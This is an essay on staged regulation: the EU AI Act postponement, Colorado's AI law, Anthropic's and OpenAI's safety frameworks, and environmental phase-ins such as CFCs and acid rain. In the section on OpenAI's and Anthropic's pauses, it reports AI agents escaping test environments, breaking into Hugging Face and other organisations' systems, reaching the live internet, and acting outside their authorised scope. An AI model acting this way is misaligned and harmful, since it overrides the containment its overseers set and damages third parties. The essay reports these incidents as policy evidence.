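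The high-risk rules impose the heaviest duties on companies. A provider must control the quality of its training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Before selling the system, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements. Legislators thus put the cheaper duties first, as they did in the rules for car exhaust and light bulbs.

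### Eight months from proposal to law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared on 19 November 2025. It would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the tools that companies need to comply with them, such as technical standards and official guidelines. Once the Commission had decided that these were available, companies would have had six months for high-risk uses and twelve for products. For high-risk uses, this meant

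start = the earlier of (Commission decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

The latest possible date for products was 2 August 2028. If the Commission had found the tools ready on 1 October 2026, the rules for hiring software would have applied from April 2027.

Parliament and governments agreed on 7 May 2026 to drop the formula and keep the two latest dates. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote on 16 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force on 27 July and delays the rules by 16 months for high-risk uses and by 12 months for products.

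| Duties | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Fines for providers of these models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| High-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
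| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

With fixed dates, companies know when they must comply, and the Commission can't delay the rules by postponing a decision. But companies also get the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are finished early.

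### The missing standards

Officially, the duties were delayed because companies would not have the standards in time. A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement into something an engineer can check. For example, the act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but a company selling software that ranks job applicants needs to know how to measure accuracy and what result is good enough. If the company follows the standard, regulators presume that it complies, and in some cases it can assess its own system instead of paying an outside body.

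The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, for these documents in May 2023, before the act was final. It did not update the request to fit the final text until June 2025, and the deadline was 31 August 2025, according to a Commission staff paper distributed by the Council of the European Union. The organisations missed that deadline. Many governments also missed their 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the act.

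In the hold-up models, companies create the case for relief by failing to invest. Under the AI Act, most of the visible failures were by the people running the regulatory system, which makes the case for relief stronger. That case isn't fully independent of the industry, because company engineers do much of the work of writing standards and could in principle gain more time by drafting slowly. But the Commission's late request for standards is a simpler explanation for at least part of the delay.

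The best-known defence of the delay comes from Caroli (2026), a former negotiator of the act. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, she writes that it was widely considered unworkable to start the requirements before the standards were final. She also points out that the core requirements stayed the same. This is a fair defence of some delay. But the standards are voluntary, and a company can comply without them at a higher cost, so the strength of the argument depends on how much higher that cost is.

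### Little evidence on cost

According to the staff paper, there were "no reliable calculations" of what compliance cost businesses, because most of the act did not yet apply. The paper instead uses a 2021 estimate made for the first draft of the law. This put the theoretical maximum at around €10,000 for a company that provides a high-risk system and follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The estimate assumed that no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk.

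The Commission's evidence on the cost of missing standards came from a survey of companies that had signed its AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the act. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to be at least 80 percent higher without standards or similar tools, and 26.67 percent expected an increase of 20 to 50 percent. These shares match 3 and 4 answers out of 15, or 6 and 8 out of 30, so the sample was probably small. For a company that would otherwise spend €10,000, an 80 percent increase would add €8,000, which is hardly enough to justify postponing a law for 16 months.

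The real cost may be much higher than the estimate. In a submission supporting the omnibus, KIBV (2026), a German association of AI companies, cites a mid-sized industrial company that says it spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without improving its product. A small legal technology company counted about a thousand pages of relevant rules. KIBV calls these cases representative, but it chose them and has an interest in relief from the rules.

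KIBV also cites a projected saving of up to €1 billion a year, which appears to cover the EU's wider package of digital reforms. The Commission projected savings of about €297 million to €433 million from the AI proposal. It published no full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing.

Legislators could have started the high-risk duties on time and postponed only the fines, as the act already did for general-purpose models. Providers of those models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Under the same arrangement, companies with high-risk systems would have had to begin the work, and regulators could have been lenient where a missing standard made the law unclear. This would have fitted the stated reason for the delay better than a general postponement, though it would not have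 solved every problem. Some products need an outside assessor before they can go on sale, and governments were late in approving the assessors.

The delay also did nothing to reduce the cost of complying with the rules once they apply. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU only gained more time. Under the new regulation's recitals, the Commission should have the support measures ready in time to avoid further delays. If the standards are late again in autumn 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument for delay with more justification.

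### Who pressed for relief

Besides a delay, industry wanted AI in twelve product sectors removed from the act, on the grounds that other safety laws already covered those products. Parliament's negotiators took up this demand, but most governments resisted. According to Caroli, Chancellor Merz then lobbied other governments and the Commission in person as the talks neared collapse, and France and Italy moved towards the German position. In the end, only machinery left the act's main framework. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

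The American government had also been pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The postponement came after this pressure, but European companies were asking for the same relief, so it is hard to tell how much the American pressure mattered.

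The evidence on access to the Commission is better. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports an analysis of the Commission's meetings in 2025 by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They found that 69 percent were with business groups and 16 percent with NGOs. The groups also describe a "reality check", a consultation event at which officials used electronic polls to ask participants which provisions were unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry. A researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory said that all but one of the 11 or 12 participants at one consultation came from industry.

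The groups conclude that the omnibus laws grew out of corporate wish lists, but a count of meetings can't establish that. The count gives a short courtesy call the same weight as a detailed negotiation, and businesses would have more meetings than NGOs about almost any rule, because they have to comply with it. The Commission also took written comments from anyone, and received 513 in autumn 2025. The poll is stronger evidence, because the people voting on which rules to weaken stood to benefit from weaker ones, and people outside the room had no vote.

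### How a delay can become an exemption

Postponing a limit usually lets more of the old product reach the market before the limit applies. Under the AI Act, a company can also keep selling the old product afterwards. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly later. The new regulation confirms that having one unit on the market by then is enough for the exemption. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring program on 1 December 2027, it can go on selling the same program for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The American exhaust limits were much stricter because they applied to every new car of a given model year, even if the design was old.

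So the 16-month delay will still have effects after it ends. Suppose companies launch 60 new hiring programs a year. The delay then adds 80 programs to the exempt group. If a quarter of those still exempt undergo a significant change each year and lose their exemption, about 25 of the 80 will remain exempt four years later.

How soon systems lose the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update software often, so many systems should come under the act fairly soon. But the exemption also gives companies a reason to delay larger improvements or describe them as minor. A company might keep selling an older, less accurate program because a better one would need a conformity assessment.

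Critics expect a rush to market before the new date. In April 2026, before the final deal, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the incentive to rush would be strongest for the riskiest systems, because those have the most obligations. The exemption does not cover the bans, which apply to old systems as well as new ones. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private employer's hiring software has no such deadline.

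Legislators set compliance deadlines for other kinds of older systems. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The rule on marking AI-generated images, sound and text gives older systems four months. After that extra time, both groups have to meet the same rules as new systems. A similar deadline for high-risk systems would have made the postponement only a delay.

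### What kept its date, and what became stricter

The omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the duties for these models still start in August 2025, and the fines start on the act's general date of 2 August 2026. The duties include risk assessment and incident reporting for the models trained with the most compute, so these duties are the part of the act closest to a limit on capability.

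The Commission probably left the duties for general-purpose AI models in place for practical reasons. They had applied for more than three months when it made its proposal, so it could no longer postpone their start date. Companies had already done much of the initial work and had an official code of practice to guide them, which weakened the argument that they needed a delay because standards were missing. The Commission also supervises these models through its own AI Office, so it did not have to wait for 27 governments to name an authority.

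The fines are a slightly better test, because they had not yet taken effect and legislators could have delayed them but chose not to. Keeping them put little burden on the industry, though, since a company that has done its paperwork pays no fines, and the duties don't stop it from training or selling a more capable model. The survival of these stages is therefore weak evidence about whether a ceiling on capability would hold.

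The same package gave the AI Office more power. It alone now supervises most applications, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand documents and access to systems, and charge a company for the cost of investigating a violation. For each day a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year could owe up to €5 million a day. The European Commission estimated that the new supervisory work would take 53 full-time posts, only 15 of which it could fill from its existing staff.

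Legislators also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. During the winter of 2025 to 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexual deepfakes on a huge scale. The ban forbids selling or using AI to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers of general image tools must take reasonable measures to prevent such use. The ban became law about half a year after the scandal. According to Caroli, the left in Parliament concentrated on winning this ban and left the right free to pursue industry's demands. The harm from the deepfakes was visible and few companies would openly defend the product, whereas the benefits of the high-risk rules are spread across job applicants and borrowers who may never learn that an AI system rejected them.

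Parliament and governments gave companies less relief than the Commission had suggested on some smaller points. The Commission wanted to give older systems six months to start marking AI-generated content, but the final law gives them four. The Commission also wanted to move the duty to promote knowledge of AI among staff from companies to governments. The final law keeps a weaker version of that duty for companies, who must support training but do not have to guarantee a particular result.

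### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado adopted one of the first broad American AI laws in May 2024. It partly overlapped with the EU's high-risk rules, including on decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite what he called reservations. The state later postponed the law's effective date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

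The postponement gave opponents time to try again to change the law. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that attempts to amend the law failed in both the 2025 regular session and a special session that Polis called partly to amend it. Polis then signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, just under two months before the original law was due to apply (Byte Back, 2026).

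The new law is much narrower. It requires documentation and consumer notices, and gives consumers certain rights, when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. EPIC says it drops many of the original safety and testing requirements. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

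The EU postponed its core requirements but kept them, so a company that prepared early for August 2026 can still use most of that work in December 2027. Colorado's safety and testing duties never applied, so companies that prepared for them early spent money unnecessarily, and those that did nothing for two years missed no deadline.

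## AI developers' own staged safety commitments

The EU needed eight months, a vote in Parliament and the agreement of member governments to postpone part of its AI Act. AI developers have also written staged schedules for themselves, which they can change without anyone else's approval. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In February 2026 it dropped the schedule's central promise, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI halted valuable work on safety grounds later that year, sometimes when no written rule clearly required it.

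### If-then commitments

These policies consist of if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer delays release or further training until certain safeguards are in place. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives an example in which the capability, or tripwire, is coaching a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model reaches the tripwire may release it only if determined users can't get such advice out of it. The developer must also keep terrorists from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

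Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, since that would mean letting amateurs build weapons. Developers use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but doing well doesn't show that a model is close. The primer therefore suggests leaving a margin by making the safeguards compulsory once test results indicate that the capability is near. Each stage then starts when the developer judges, from its own tests, that it should.

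If-then commitments are easy to adopt for much the same reason that distant deadlines are. They promise strong safeguards to people who expect dangerous models soon, while people who doubt such models will ever exist expect to pay for little more than testing.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level requires tighter security and stricter controls on use. The 2023 version required Anthropic to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

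Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The list of policy changes in Anthropic (2026) includes an April clarification that the company remained free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", a freedom any company has without a policy.

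Anthropic explained that it had hoped other developers would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or shape laws. This had only partly happened. It also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. One executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That phrase, the standard image of a commitment device, refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

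In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. It has met at least one goal early. By January 2027, it was supposed to have an internal method that matched paid outsiders at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. It finished in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Meeting that goal took research effort but didn't require Anthropic to give up a product.

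The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic did harm by walking back its promises, even if it had strong reasons. In a companion post, he writes that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions, and calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The reversal is another example of time inconsistency, this time by a company rather than a government. The research centre GovAI is more lenient in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

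I find GovAI's argument fairly persuasive as a judgement of what Anthropic should have done in 2026. But GovAI concedes that the 2023 pledge was not credible once keeping it became expensive.

### Revisions close to a threshold

Anthropic had changed the policy several times before, often when a requirement was about to matter.

| Change | What was happening |
|---|---|
| October 2024: six months between rounds of tests instead of three | The latest round had finished three days late |
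| May 2025: no need for the ASL-3 security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Anthropic first applied ASL-3 eight days later, to Claude Opus 4 |
| February 2026: no pledge to pause | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research |
| April 2026: a narrower reading of the threshold for accelerating AI research | Anthropic declared this threshold met in November |

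The October 2024 review also found that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Others were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make the policy more flexible.

The timing doesn't prove a motive, although it looks bad. A company studies a threshold's wording most closely when it is about to apply it, so honest corrections would also cluster at that point. Some revisions also added requirements. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Still, in every case the company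 that would have to pay to meet a stage's requirements also set those requirements.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The threshold in the table's last row concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Version 3.0 described this as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If AI let researchers do twice as much work but a chip shortage meant models improved only 50 percent faster, the threshold would be met on the productivity reading but not on Anthropic's. The company said the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

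METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public Risk Report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR used a more recent baseline than the policy does, but the wide range suggests that it is hard to tell when progress has doubled, even with unusual access.

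Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, had warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the prospectus to say it had done so. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself.

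Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before its current models had clearly met it, and when it was about to go public. Its shares began trading nine days later, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. But the declaration no longer committed Anthropic to much. The 2025 version of its policy called for safeguards beyond ASL-3 at the corresponding threshold and required Anthropic to pause if they weren't ready. Under the current version, it has to consider measures such as wider monitoring, stronger infrastructure and more testing, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

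### When a competitor moves first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. Models at "High" need adequate safeguards before release, and models at "Critical" also need them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

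In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or add other protections, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it revised the framework to say that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has released something dangerous without comparable safeguards, while under Anthropic's policy a comparable model is enough. A weakness of both is that the least careful company that can build a risky model influences what the others require of themselves. Suppose three careful developers would each hold back such a model as long as the others do, and a fourth has no policy. Once the fourth releases one, each of the three has an accepted reason to relax its own requirements.

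Anthropic replies that a company that pauses alone may let its competitors move ahead. This is a good argument against relying on individual pledges but a weaker one for relaxing safeguards, because a second dangerous model adds to the danger of the first unless the two are close substitutes in every respect, including who can steal or misuse them.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra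 over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider stop. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating. The new requirements caused "significant costs and delays", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the extra monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

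OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, starting with selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group can use the model's full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's decision to stop work is the best evidence that a written commitment can matter. The company's framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and it stopped while the evidence was still preliminary. But the Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks earlier, so it is impossible to know whether the framework alone would have been enough. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

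The September pause had a clearer cause. On the 20th, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese outlet IT Home. The incident explains this pause better than the framework's High and Critical thresholds, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement but not escaping containment.

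Afterwards, on 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it still described full safety cases as "aspirational". By then it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was revising its policy as its models reached the thresholds, but the changes it described would make the safeguards stricter.

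OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the model as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. Shelving it probably cost more than the training pauses, because the model was close to earning money. The decision didn't keep OpenAI out of the market for long, however. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) links to a 17 November report on the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra.

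### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic wrote in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations that month and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had recently found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, so an incident again seems to be the main reason.

After its shares began trading in November, Anthropic said it had slowed the development of new models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that the six-week delay is due to last until January, when the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others. Amodei said the delay was unrelated to any known or suspected incidents.

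The current policy doesn't require this delay either, although Anthropic had just met its threshold for accelerated research. Outside pressure may have contributed. In September Amodei had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and in *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, a group that included Nobel laureates accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The company had already raised its money when it announced the delay, so it is less likely to have been trying to impress new investors.

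At OpenAI, pressure is harder to separate from the incidents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that listing the company's shares would be "ill-advised" with so much happening on safety (Hindustan Times, *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). But the August pauses came before both that remark and Amodei's call to slow down.

Most of these decisions also protected the companies. A developer whose models break into other companies' computers risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will accept weeks of delay after a safety scare, but little evidence of whether they would hold back a profitable model for a year when nothing had gone wrong.

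### From a company's promise to a law

In the terms of the hold-up example, P, the cost of abandoning a stage, is low for a company's own policy. Anthropic faced criticism for dropping its pledge, but it did not need approval from a legislature or a court. Its decision shows that competition can lead even a company that built its reputation on safety to break a voluntary promise. The decision is weaker evidence about a legal limit, which would bind every developer in the country and so remove much of the reason Anthropic gave. Foreign competitors would remain, though, and a government could use them in the same way as an excuse to abandon the limit.

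Turning a company's policy into law may also change what the company promises, because a developer that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can change it if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticises the compliance framework as weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models.

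A legislature could write the requirements itself, but it would need to know what to require. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight, then moving towards specific rules as regulators learn. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but that their incentives differ from the public interest. Anthropic's experience supports the case for oversight, since METR found an understatement in a report the company wrote about itself. It also suggests that a law with stages triggered by capability would need a regulator with access to developers' internal data, and a rule for what happens when the evidence is unclear.

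The pauses are evidence against one objection a regulator would probably hear, that stopping frontier training is impractical. OpenAI stopped its most capable models for 11 days and then resumed them, and it has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

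## What separated the schedules that held from those that slipped

Most of the stages in the table below took effect late, in weakened form or not at all. The table leaves out the easiest stages, such as the halogen limits for light bulbs and the first duties under the EU AI Act, which took effect on time.

| Stage | Who set the numbers | Cost of complying | Main devices | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
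| US exhaust: hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide | Congress | Moderate once catalysts worked | Statute, one-year escape clause | In force at full strength | 5 and 6 years |
| US exhaust: nitrogen oxides | Congress | High, technology least ready | Same statute | Relaxed, then restored | 18 years |
| California's electric cars | State agency | Stayed high | Review every two years | Dropped or rewritten | Never applied as written |
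| CFCs | Treaty parties | Fell sharply | Trade bans, fund, fast adjustments | Tightened from half to zero | None |
| Methyl bromide | Treaty parties | Stayed high for growers | Same treaty, yearly exemptions | Exemptions fell to zero | 12 years |
| US total for HFCs | Congress | Low so far | Statute, tradable allowances | In force | None |
| US product limits for HFCs | Federal agency | Disputed | One-year notice for new limits | Relaxed | Up to 5 years |
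| Cellulosic biofuel | Congress | Stayed high | Automatic waiver | 4 percent of the 2022 volume | Never met |
| Light bulbs, second stage | Congress | Fell sharply | Automatic default | In force | 2.6 years, 3.6 in shops |
| Air conditioners | Federal agency | No figures | Anti-backsliding clause | In force | None |
| EU cars, 2015 and 2020 | EU legislators | Fines far below forecast | Fines, pooling | Largely met, partly through counting rules | None |
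| EU cars, 2025 | EU legislators | High in 2024 | Fines, pooling | Averaged over three years | Up to 2 years |
| EU cars, 2035 | EU legislators | Disputed | Scheduled review | Still law, under revision | Not yet due |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | EU legislators | No reliable figures | Fixed dates | Postponed | 16 months |
| Colorado's AI law | State legislature | No figures | Statute | Replaced | Never applied |
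| Anthropic's pledge to pause | The company | Rose with competition | None outside the company | Dropped | Lasted 29 months |

Four entries show no delay: CFCs, the HFC total, air conditioners and the EU's earlier car targets. A stage might hold because compliance became cheap, because the law was hard to change, or because some companies gained from enforcement.

### Cheap compliance, firm law or companies that gained

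Cost predicts fairly well whether a stage eventually takes effect. Battery cars, cellulosic fuel and the alternatives to methyl bromide stayed expensive or inadequate, and none of those stages applied as written on its original date. Cost is much worse at predicting when a stage takes effect. The Department of Energy blocked the bulb standard when a household could comply for about $2, and EPA postponed its limits on supermarket refrigeration after at least one manufacturer had expanded a factory to meet them.

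Low cost is also partly a result of a credible schedule. In the example with P, the bill is much lower for an industry that has prepared, and companies prepare when they expect the stage to hold. A low final bill is therefore not enough to show that the stage held because it was cheap.

Some stages can be compared under the same law. A single 1970 statute set all three exhaust limits, but the nitrogen oxide limit took effect more than a decade after the other two. One treaty covered both CFCs and methyl bromide. In both cases, the stages with the readier technology kept closer to schedule, so a firm law evidently isn't enough.

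HFCs allow the opposite comparison, because two legal forms cover the same gases. Congress set the limit on total HFCs by statute, and EPA set the product dates by regulation. One administration moved some of the product dates by five years but left the total alone. This and the air conditioner ruling are probably the best evidence in the table that legal form matters, although the limit on the total won't be seriously tested until 2029.

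Companies that gained from enforcement appear among the failures as well as the successes. DuPont wanted CFCs gone, but makers of cellulosic fuel, CO2 refrigeration and electric cars also wanted their schedules enforced, and those schedules slipped. One difference may be that the CFC limit applied to DuPont itself. Once it had substitutes to sell, the opposition lost a major producer. Hillphoenix and the biofuel producers wanted a rule imposed on their customers, and the customers went on lobbying against it. (Volvo and Polestar fit this less neatly, since the EU's targets do apply to them, but they are a small part of the industry.)

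Nobody can separate the three explanations in the case of CFCs. Substitutes made compliance cheap and gave producers something to sell, and the substitutes arrived quickly partly because companies expected the treaty to hold.

### The acid rain programme

An American schedule from 1990 comes closer than most to the ideal. It was designed to cut the sulphur dioxide from power plants that causes acid rain, and Congress passed it by 89 votes to 11 in the Senate and 401 to 21 in the House. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes its two phases. From 1995, the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units had to cut their emissions. In 2000, on schedule, the programme expanded to about 3,200 units under a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.

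Plants received free allowances, each good for one ton, which they could sell or bank. A plant that exceeded its allowances owed a fine of $2,000 for each ton over, while an allowance cost $273 at EPA's auction in 2004. Plants therefore had little reason to break the limit, and compliance was nearly 100 percent.

Banking allowed emissions to stay above the cap after it took effect. Power plants emitted 10.2 million tons in 2004 and didn't get down to 8.95 million until 2007. Companies had earned the right to emit the extra tons by cutting more than they had to in the 1990s, so the extra tons weren't a concession. Many companies also owned banked allowances that would have lost value if Congress had loosened the cap. This may have helped protect the second phase, although Schmalensee and Stavins don't test it.

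Costs were well below forecast, partly through luck. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 had let railways set their own freight rates, and the average rate for carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power plants then fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. About a third of the early emission cuts came from the railway reform and the rest from the allowance programme. More than half of the first 263 units complied mainly by switching or blending coal, and only about a tenth installed scrubbers, the expensive equipment that removes sulphur from exhaust gas.

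The programme later became less effective because the government wanted a stricter one. Research in the 1990s linked fine particles from sulphur dioxide to far more illness and death than previously assumed, and estimates of the programme's yearly benefits rose to between $59 billion and $116 billion, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. But Congress had given EPA no power to lower the cap. A bill to lower it died in committee in 2005. EPA then issued a rule under another part of the Clean Air Act that required plants in many eastern states to hand in three allowances for every ton they emitted. In July 2008 a court struck the rule down, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day.

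EPA's 2011 replacement rule gave each state its own limit and restricted trade between states, so hardly anyone needed the old national allowances. They sold for 56 cents each at the 2012 auction. At that price, 10,000 allowances that a company had saved were worth $5,600, down from more than $12 million at the 2005 peak.

Tighter regulation therefore destroyed the value of the savings held by companies that had prepared early, which the hold-up models treat as the less common danger. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments could lower the limits on CFCs within the existing system, but EPA had to build a second system alongside the first, and the first became worthless.

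### How often costs come in below forecast

Compliance often costs less than predicted, but not so reliably that a government could ignore most pleas for relief. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecast and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast was too high for 12 and too low for 6.

Many of the overestimates occurred because the rules achieved less than regulators expected. Suppose regulators expect 100 factories to spend $1 million each, and only 70 comply. The total cost is 30 percent below forecast, but each factory that complied spent what regulators expected, and pollution fell by less than they promised. The journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), identifies incomplete compliance as one source of such errors. Where regulators overestimated the cost per unit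 of pollution removed, unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason, especially under rules that relied on economic incentives. The acid rain programme fits that pattern.

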